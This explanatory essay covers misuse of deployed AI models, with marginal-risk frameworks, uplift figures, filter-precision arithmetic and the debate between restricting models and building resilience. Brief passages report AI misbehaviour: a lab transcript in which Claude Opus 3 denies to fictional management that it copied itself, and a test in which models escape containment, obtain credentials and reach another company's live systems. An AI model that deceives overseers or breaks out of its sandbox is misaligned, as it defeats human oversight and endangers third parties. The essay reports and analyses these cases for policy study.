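# Misuse of deployed AI models: how serious it is, and how precisely regulation can control it

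## What counts as misuse, and how its risk is measured

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm. Fraudsters use models to clone voices, hackers use them to write malicious code, and other people use them to make sexual images of acquaintances without their consent. Some developers fear that a user will one day get real help with a biological weapon. Most of these models are general-purpose. They can write, program, draw or answer questions on almost any subject, and their makers did not build them for crime. The debate is about how serious misuse is and how precisely regulation can control it, stopping harmful uses without restricting the legitimate ones that look much like them.

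How precise regulation needs to be depends on how serious misuse is. Nearly every measure against misuse also hinders some good uses, which *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. A rule that blocks many honest users does more harm than good if misuse does little damage, but may be worth having if misuse could kill thousands of people. Much of the disagreement over AI regulation is therefore about how large the danger is.

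### Misuse, accidents and misalignment

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetent use. They admit that "harmful" is a contested, political word, so they keep to cases that most people would recognise as harm.

In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of breaking into computer systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites the developer's report and adds that people stepped in only at critical decision points. This is a clear case of misuse because a person intended the break-in, even though software did most of the work.

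Accidents happen without anyone misusing the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from April 2025, when OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version.

Models can also act against the wishes of the people in charge of them, which researchers call misalignment. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a laboratory transcript in which researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then sent it messages from a fictional management that planned to replace it. The management asked how a copy of the model had ended up on another server. In its working notes, the model weighed the danger of admitting the act, and in its reply it denied that it could copy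 itself. Because the researchers' instruction had pushed the model towards this behaviour, the transcript illustrates misalignment but does not show how common it is.

One incident can belong to two categories at once. For example, a criminal may use an AI agent to attack one company, and the agent may also damage another that he didn't intend to harm. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Identity checks and account bans work against people with bad aims, but they would have done nothing about GPT-4o's flattery.

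### Models, safeguards and uplift

A deployed model is one that people outside its developer can use now. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. What a model does depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. ("Open source" is a stricter term, and usually implies that the training code and data are public too.) OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because GPT-4o is closed. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is downloaded over 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

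Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes several. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, suppress the dangerous capability, or restrict access to vetted users and uses. Many developers also monitor accounts, ban abusers and add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. A user who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can switch off any filter outside the weights. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could do this by deleting a few lines of code.

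Safeguards are hard to design because the same tool can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, a property called dual use. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, penalised molecules for predicted toxicity. In 2021 two researchers swapped a 1 and a 0 so that it used the same predictions to reward toxicity instead. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX.

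Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other tools they have. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 34% with the model, whereas 4.7 times the success rate would be 47%.

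### The path from intent to harm

For a feasible protocol to cause harm, someone must have the motive, acquire the knowledge, obtain the materials and carry out the work, and the target's defences must then fail. The MegaSyn list supplied only the knowledge. A poisoner would still have to obtain controlled chemicals, make the compound and spread it.

In an invented example, an attacker who already has the motive has a 20% chance of getting the knowledge right, a 5% chance of obtaining the materials, a 10% chance of carrying out the work and a 50% chance of getting past the defences. If the steps are independent, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds. If a model then makes every attacker's knowledge perfect, one attempt in 400 succeeds, which is five times as many as before, but 399 in 400 still fail. People who disagree about AI risk tend to quote different parts of this result, either the fivefold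 increase or the high failure rate. A better source of knowledge could not raise the success rate further, because the knowledge step is already certain to succeed. Further gains would have to come from other steps, for instance from a model that coaches a novice through the laboratory work.

Analysts therefore look for the steps that hold attackers back. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) does this for hacking by breaking attacks into phases and combining the security firm Mandiant's records of real breaches with experts' estimates of the resources each phase takes. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) count a phase as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. AI that greatly reduces the resources needed for a bottleneck changes the danger far more than AI that speeds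 up a phase that was already easy.

The bottleneck also depends on who is attacking, so an uplift figure for "people" in general hides differences between attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that in biology, lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting, but are still held back by their lack of expertise and physical skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn the same information into something usable. Insiders can bypass the checks. States may gain least in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialists and advanced laboratories.

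Society can intervene at any point on the path to harm. Nonproliferation reduces risk by limiting who can obtain a capability, such as a model or a chemical precursor. Resilience reduces it later, by strengthening the targets and their ability to recover. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer later interventions because more is known by then. For example, a bank can see that a transfer is suspicious when the developer of the model that wrote the email could not. They make an exception where later defences are weak and the harm is very large, as with nuclear weapons, where states try to restrict the capability itself.

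### Marginal risk

Search engines and older programs can do much of what a model can do for a criminal. Marginal risk is the harm that a model or a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step procedure for assessing this risk. The procedure was written for open-weight models and borrows its form from threat modelling in computer security.

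1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how it would work, who would attempt it and with what resources.
2. Establish the existing risk, the level of this harm in the absence of open models.
3. Establish the existing defences, both technical (spam filters) and legal (criminal penalties).
4. Gather evidence of marginal risk: what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the addition, including with AI.
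6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to two cases and got opposite answers. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low. Attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and patch flaws first, and the team knew of no proven case of criminals doing it with open models. They judged the marginal risk of sexual images of real people to be considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but people could now adapt an open model to depict a particular person and pass the adapted model on to users with no skill, and plausible defences looked hard to carry out.

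The verdict on software flaws shows why the sixth step is needed. It dates from February 2024 and was based on the assumption that AI progress would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Bengio and colleagues report that in a later US government competition, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The competition was for defenders, so the result does not refute the verdict, but marginal risk has to be reassessed whenever capabilities change.

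Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found the analysis incomplete in six. They considered the studies insufficient to show an increase in risk, but did not call them wrong. In a summary, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) called one MIT study a cautionary tale because it did not compare open models with closed ones or with web search. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

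The framework's creators list its limits. It does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It also covers only known dangers.

### How the baseline changes the answer

To quantify marginal risk, Murray and colleagues multiply three quantities: how often people attempt an attack, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. They estimate each without AI and then with it. Estimating them separately is useful because AI can change them by different amounts. For example, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates it likely or probable that AI-assisted planning will raise both the attempt rate and the success rate, but only a realistic possibility that it will raise severity.

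In this invented example, criminals before AI attempt an attack 1,000 times a year and succeed 1% of the time. With AI, they attempt it 1,200 times a year and succeed 1.5% of the time. Every success does the same harm.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 1.0% | 10 |
| An earlier model is available | 1,200 | 1.4% | 16.8 |
| The new model is available | 1,200 | 1.5% | 18 |

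Compared with a world without AI, there are 8 more harms. The 200 extra attempts would have produced 2 of them at the old success rate. The other 6 come from better attempts, which raised the success rate by half a percentage point across all 1,200. If the improvement is counted first, the split becomes 5 from better attempts and 3 from extra ones, so such a breakdown should state its order. The split matters in practice because limits on bulk use address the extra attempts, while safeguards on expert advice address the better ones.

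Now suppose that the earlier model in the middle row was already in circulation when the new one came out. The new model then adds 1.2 harms, although neither the model nor the number of victims has changed.

Both figures are correct. The 8 matters for judging how much harm AI does and how much a society should spend on defending itself. The 1.2 matters for deciding whether withholding this one model would help, though small additions can build up over successive releases. A company that cites the 1.2 when asked how much harm AI does makes its product look safer than the evidence allows, while a critic who blames all 8 harms on the newest model overstates the harm it adds.

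Researchers and companies do not agree on which baseline to use when measuring risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a world with no significant use of AI as its baseline and compares it with one in which every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully. Many developers instead compare a new model with their competitors' models. European transport regulation similarly requires that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that mature safety-critical industries apply their criteria against a stable baseline, whereas AI organisations have no shared baseline.

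### What precision means

A control can wrongly block a legitimate request, which is a false positive, or wrongly allow a harmful one, which is a false negative. A developer can eliminate false negatives by blocking everything, or false positives by blocking nothing, so a control is precise only if it keeps both low. A rule is over-inclusive if it catches many harmless cases and under-inclusive if it misses many harmful ones, and some rules are both. Anderljung and Hazell imagine an image filter that rejects any prompt containing the swimming term "breast stroke" but allows a prompt for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid, which would look like blood.

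They also give a formula for how much imprecision is tolerable, which multiplies two ratios. The first is the total harm of the misuses divided by the total value of the legitimate uses. The second is the share of misuses that a control catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake, adjusted for how strongly the control affects each. If the product is above 1, the control prevents more harm than the value it destroys, before counting what it costs to run.

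In another invented case, a service receives a million legitimate requests and 100 harmful ones. Each harmful request does 1,000 times as much damage as a legitimate one does good, so the first part is 0.1. A filter blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the legitimate ones, so the second part is 18. Because the product, 1.8, is above 1, the filter is worth having even though it blocks 50,000 legitimate requests to stop 90 harmful ones. If a harmful request did only 100 times as much damage, the product would be 0.18 and the same filter would do more harm than good. At 100,000 times, closing the service entirely would be justified.

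Laws are prone to the same two errors as filters, and are often based on less information about each case. A common legal tool is the compute threshold, which applies rules to a model based on the amount of computation used to train it. The threshold is easy to state and check, but computation is only a proxy for danger. A high threshold can cover a large model that only translates and miss a small program like MegaSyn.

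## Do deployed models already threaten mass harm? Two opposed views

Some people think somebody could soon use an available model to kill large numbers of people or disable essential services, so governments should restrict the most capable models before that happens. Others accept that people will misuse models but would put most of the effort into protecting the targets. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this second view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. (Kapoor also led the 2024 study of marginal risk.) The paper describes AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that will change society over decades.

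In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) called Narayanan and Kapoor's essay one of the best and wisest pieces he had read on AI. He agreed that its account fitted the job market so far, but he was much less reassured about the dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

### The case for restricting models before an attack

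In a hypothetical example, ordinary misuse of AI kills 100 people a year, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million. The expected toll of such an attack is 1,000 deaths a year, ten times that of all other misuse, although most people would never see one in their lifetime.

Engineered pandemics are the usual candidate for such an attack, because a pathogen spreads without further effort from the attacker. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that a single release could reach the whole world before anyone mounted an effective defence, which would let a small group do as much damage as an army.

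The arithmetic supports restricting AI only if models make the attack more likely. *Dark Speculation* (2025) bases its view that they do on an argument from the writer Holden Karnofsky. Hardly anyone both knows how to make a biological weapon and wants to use one, which has protected everyone else. AI could let people who want to use such a weapon learn how to make it.

Developers now treat mass harm from their models as possible. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established this. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI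 first used "High" for biology in July 2025, also as a precaution, and has since rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models could give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

A precautionary rating is weaker evidence than a measurement of harm. It still deserves some weight because a higher rating commits the company to safeguards that cost money and annoy customers. However, a higher rating also advertises how powerful the product is.

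Some violent groups already use AI. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years ago. Juelich also describes a test that the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026. When its investigators prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, all four produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. However, a plan supplies only the knowledge for an attack, and the test does not show how much of that knowledge a would-be bomber could have found with a search engine.

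The last premise is that waiting for proof could take too long. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000, the probability of a decade without one is 99%, compared with 100% if the chance is zero. Such a decade therefore gives almost no information about which is true, and the first clear evidence might be an attack. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may turn out useless or harmful, while late ones may leave society exposed.

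Thompson concluded that AI is not a normal technology. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he was most troubled that AI systems develop new abilities that even their developers did not foresee. He argued that the government must stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous when a technology is "abnormal" in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that he does not specify which products, or how the government should stop their sale.

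### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, gives a more concrete account. Stephen Casper, who also led the study of open-weight risk management, wrote it with co-authors at Harvard. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work back to the causes. Here the causes are specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments over a model's life. The study ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

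Casper described the group's findings to Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The group counts a terrorist incident as "major" if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds it took from existing laws on frontier AI. Casper expects the danger to come through biology, chemistry or hacking, the areas that companies and government institutes already watch most closely. He also expects the attacker to have used an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

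The second expectation excludes only one important possibility, a closed model with good safeguards, so it amounts to a prediction that good safeguards work. A fair test would require defining "poor" before the attack, because any safeguard that failed will look poor afterwards.

Casper's threshold is also far below the million deaths on which the calculation depends. Timothy McVeigh's 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people without any help from AI. The group could be right about the first major attack even if AI does little to make a pandemic more likely. An attack that kills 60 people would be terrible, but it would not by itself outweigh the harm from all other misuse, so a case for sweeping restrictions has to rest on the risk of the larger event.

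The threshold also complicates how companies divide up the danger, because an ordinary bomb could meet it as easily as a nerve agent. Breaking Defense (2026) recommends that laboratories give conventional attacks similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire experts in terrorism.

### The case for resilience

In their first essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of bioweapons real and expect terrorists to find some use for language models. But they argue that this doesn't make bioterrorism an "AI risk", any more than online information about weapons makes it an internet risk.

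Their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability, not on AI spreading slowly through the economy. As they point out, an attacker can use a new tool without reorganising a company around it. Critics sometimes miss this. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI could have gradual effects and still be unlike anything before it. That is a fair criticism of the label, but it does not refute the argument about misuse. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they wrote to clear up such misreadings, concedes that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

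What they oppose is "extraordinary" intervention, a matter of degree for which they give three marks:

1. It is precautionary. The government restricts an activity because of harm that it expects, before anyone has demonstrated the harm. The intervention is more extraordinary if a less restrictive alternative, such as resilience, could deal with the same risk.
2. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model falls on the company and its honest users, when the culprit is the person who would have misused it.
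3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention with more of these marks needs a stronger justification, and precaution can sometimes be warranted. Narayanan and Kapoor place voluntary testing before release low on the scale. The US executive order of 2 June 2026, which CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* describes, told agencies to set up such a voluntary review. It has the third mark, because the president acted by order, but barely the second, because companies may decline to take part. Laws against harms that are already happening lack the first mark, and Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, notes that the argument does not extend to laws on present problems such as deepfakes.

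Their main practical objection is that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent because the techniques for building it are well known and rival states can match the best models within months. Training requires advanced chips, which are a physical bottleneck, but anyone who has a finished model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. If someone leaks the weights, or a breakthrough makes training cheap, a society that relied on withholding the model has no other defense. They add that concentrating AI in a few companies creates its own dangers. When many applications run on one company's model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread widely in the 2000s.

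A government that tried to keep a capability from every attacker would have to keep adding restrictions, first on open-weight models, then on paid access to closed ones, and then perhaps on the movement of researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. They point out that the US government once tried to control encryption software and bomb-making instructions, and eventually rolled back or narrowed those controls.

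Resilience relies on defences in many places. Mail filters, browser warnings, operating-system protections and staff training already help stop phishing, fraudulent email that tricks people into giving up passwords. These defences work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Against biological attack, Narayanan and Kapoor propose better screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts look for gaps in the controls by trying to use AI to make dangerous compounds. They would also fund early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents. Most of these measures would be useful however AI turned out. The exception is their support for releasing open models, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

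### Whole attacks and flaw-finding tools

Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical evidence comes from software security. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. A symbolic execution engine works through the paths a program could take and looks for inputs that lead to trouble. For years, such tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, including attackers, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders gained more, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems. They ask why language models would require extraordinary measures when society absorbed these tools without them.

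One reason is that a fuzzer only reports that a program crashed. A person must still work out whether the crash is exploitable, write the exploit, choose a victim, break in, move through the network and find something worth stealing. An AI agent can now do most of that work. A Chinese state-sponsored campaign used Anthropic's Claude to carry out the largely automated break-ins that came to light in November 2025, according to State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* If the 80–90% that Claude did is a share of the labour, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations.

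A second case demonstrates the same ability, although it did not involve misuse. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a supposedly isolated test, had obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats the episode as largely a failure of containment, and argues that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems without owning a frontier model. That argument supports the resilience view, but it assumes the organisation has the staff to do this.

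Many have no such staff. When a software company uses AI to find and fix a flaw, a hospital that runs the software is safe only after someone there installs the fix. Narayanan and Kapoor concede most of this. They expect real risk to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and do not think the transition will be smooth by default. They recall that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites. They also accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. The comparison with fuzzers is convincing for large software makers but weak for organisations like these.

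The comparison hardly applies in biology, since nobody can patch the human body overnight. Instead, the two rely on defences against the later steps of an attack, and argue that whatever works against existing bioterrorism will also work against the AI-assisted kind. That is true of each attempt, but the number of successful attacks could still rise if AI leads to more competent attempts. If a defence stops 99% of competent attempts, ten times as many of them would mean ten times as many successes, even though the defence works as well as before.

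Resilience also has to be built. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports, from expert panels on AI and cyber risk, that incentives and liability rules often reward organisations for letting risks accumulate, which weakens investment in security. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the US government has neglected resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. By their own first criterion, a restriction is more extraordinary when a viable alternative exists. Resilience is not yet a viable alternative in a town whose hospital cannot afford a security team, so an emergency restriction is easier to defend there than their argument suggests, at least until the hospital gets the funding.

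### Whether expected harm sets any limit

The case for restriction has the opposite weakness, because it can seem to justify anything. On expected-harm reasoning, a restriction is worth having if

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, *s* is the share of that chance that the restriction removes, *H* is the harm the attack would do and *C* is the yearly cost of the restriction. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, *s* at 10% and *H* at a million deaths, the restriction saves 100 lives a year on average. With *p* at 1 in 100,000 it saves one.

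Nobody knows the probability *p* to within a factor of 100. Narayanan and Kapoor say that sound probabilities come either from many similar past events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

Surveys of experts do not resolve this difficulty. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts ranked weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe of 24 risks. Even assuming that companies and governments adopted cost-effective precautions, the panel put the probability of catastrophe above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five of them. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 78% or higher. Either the experts think many of the risks overlap, or they are extremely pessimistic.

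*H* may be easier to estimate. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. This would make claims about damage more rigorous, but the likelihood of an attack would remain as uncertain as before.

If *H* is large enough, almost any *p* will justify almost any restriction. Anderljung and Hazell's formula has the same feature. Only *s* and *C* can then limit which restrictions are justified, and advocates of restriction discuss them less. A ban on one company's model removes little risk if attackers can turn to a similar one, so *s* may be close to zero. *C* includes the attacks that defenders would have used the banned model to prevent. Some of those attacks could be catastrophic too, in which case the restriction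 reduces one very large risk and increases another. However large the imagined disaster, expected harm can therefore justify a particular restriction only with evidence about what that restriction does.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather avoid the calculation. They prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions prove wrong, and they argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The first principle is sensible where such policies are sufficient, but it doesn't tell governments what to do where they are not. A government that leaves a dangerous model on the market is also assuming something about *p*, even if it never estimates it.

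### Where the two sides part

They disagree first about how much models add now. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, in West Point's counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, finds that many of the threats people anticipate remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable tools to sophisticated ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". History gives good reason to doubt that terrorists will attempt exotic weapons, but less reason to doubt that they will use chatbots, which are cheap and easy to use. Dynamite was also easy to use, and it helped create modern terrorism. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI. Interviews such as Juelich's begin to supply that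 knowledge, and controlled trials can measure whether a model's help gets a novice past the planning stage.

The second disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more, and the answer may vary from place to place. A software company can search its own code for flaws before criminals do, but a rural clinic cannot, and a population facing a new pathogen may wait months for a vaccine. Narayanan's World Bank talk, in *AI as Normal Technology*, summed up the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks with the words "We have work to do but we're on track." That seems too optimistic given the concession about hospitals and power grids. A better measure than the number of flaws AI finds would be how quickly the weakest organisations fix them, compared with how quickly attackers exploit them.

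Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available capabilities lag the frontier by a few months at most, and conclude that governments should concentrate on resilience. Withholding a model for those few months can still be valuable if people use the time. Suppose that a capability adds 1,000 expected deaths a year and that withholding it for six months prevents all of them in that time. If nothing else changes, the delay saves 500 lives once. If defenders also use the six months to halve the danger permanently, it saves another 500 lives in every later year. Delay and resilience therefore work better together than the argument between the two camps implies, and a delay is hard to justify if nobody uses it to prepare.

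The last dispute is over how precisely controls on a model can target misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the context that determines whether a request is harmful, such as whether a persuasive email is for marketing or for fraud. If so, controls on the model will either obstruct honest users or miss determined criminals. Supporters of restriction can reply that this argument is weaker for a narrow set of requests that few people have a legitimate reason to make, such as detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, than for everyday tasks. This reply supports filtering those requests, or giving access to vetted specialists, much better than it supports withholding a whole model.

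Both sides also have reason to settle these questions before an attack, because rules that a government writes in the weeks after one are unlikely to be precise. In October 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that they greatly influenced the thinking of President Bush and his war cabinet. Breaking Defense warns that a major AI-enabled attack could likewise bring unpredictable, heavy-handed regulation.

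## The charge that safety work targets future systems

Governments that write rules before an attack also face the complaint that the rules, and much of the research behind them, deal with AI systems nobody has built yet. People make this complaint for two nearly opposite reasons. Some believe that attention to hypothetical systems draws effort away from people whom AI is harming now (the neglect charge). Others believe that rules written for abilities that models don't have impose burdens today and protect nobody (the prematurity charge). Both groups may oppose the same bill, but the first wants governments to intervene more in today's AI and the second wants them to intervene less.

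### Neglect of people harmed now

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues, whose 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper had warned about large language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They wrote that the letter focused on the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harm already under way. They listed worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

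These critics wanted laws that would make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products produce. Much of what they object to is not misuse, because the company is at fault rather than a user. A developer could keep every fraudster off its service and still leave most of their complaint unaddressed.

The journal *Nature* argued similarly that June, in an editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's argument that talk of doom feeds a race between nations, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them, and that it lets a few executives dominate the discussion. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) adds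 that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It argues that industry leaders should shut down their data centres at once if they really think that current systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out.

Critics differ on how talk about a future catastrophe could hurt anyone today. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) gives a psychological explanation, that misinformation and privacy hazards look trivial next to human annihilation. An essay in Undark gives an economic one, that money and attention are finite. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the outcome these critics fear as "deferred justice", in which fairness waits until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

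The 2026 versions of the charge are mostly about politics. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, starts with a December 1953 meeting where American cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies take a radically different approach, flooding the debate with potential future risks. Gebru made a related argument in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), saying that companies market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

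### Rules for abilities that models lack

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Newsom worried that the bill could burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation. He also objected that it overlooked smaller, specialised models, which could be at least as disruptive.

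These objections conflict. The worry about burdens is the prematurity charge, since companies would bear the burdens now to protect against something that might never happen. The worry about small models is that the bill would not have covered a program like MegaSyn. But covering small models too would burden many more developers.

The general case for waiting is that people are bad at forecasting technology. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* accepts that people should anticipate near-term developments, but argues that the unknowns grow so quickly over time that planning around longer forecasts is impractical. A rule based on a bad forecast may require tests for the wrong danger and still cost money every year.

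Supporters of open-weight models have a particular reason to worry about a duty to monitor users. A company that runs its model as a service could meet such a duty, but a developer that publishes its weights would find it almost impossible, because it cannot watch what people do with them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges this difficulty and calls for such developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release.

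Overly strict rules could also destroy something valuable. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than the year before, and a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Özcan and colleagues also cite an estimate that open-source software will eventually add about 2.2% to national incomes. But that estimate covers ordinary software, and they found few studies of what open-weight AI contributes. The loss from restricting open-weight AI is therefore partly a forecast too, a weakness that opponents of early rules seldom mention.

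Open models also had political support by 2025. The declaration from the Paris AI summit that February, which had 64 signatories, endorsed open-source AI for the public but did not address the particular problems of advanced models.

The two charges are easy to confuse. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserve full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. His position sounds like Gebru's, but Meta was a leading publisher of open-weight models, and the law that Gebru and colleagues wanted might have cost Meta more than SB 1047 would have. If builders are responsible for their products' outputs, a company that publishes weights could be liable for what strangers do with copies it cannot withdraw.

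A politician can also accept both charges. Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the one about catastrophes. This position is coherent, but its merit depends on correctly judging which harms are still hypothetical.

The two charges also need different evidence. The neglect charge is that victims would get more help if people talked less about catastrophe, which is a claim about cause and effect. The prematurity charge depends on what models can do and what burdens the rules would impose. Proof that a model can break into a bank would answer the claim that rules on AI hacking are premature, but it would not show whether talk of catastrophe reduces the help given to people who lost their savings to voice-cloning scams.

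### What counts of papers can measure

Several groups have tried to settle the charge of neglect by counting what researchers publish. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five large companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. Using a language model, they classified 1,178 of these as safety or reliability work. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and other areas where deployed models can do harm. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers matched.

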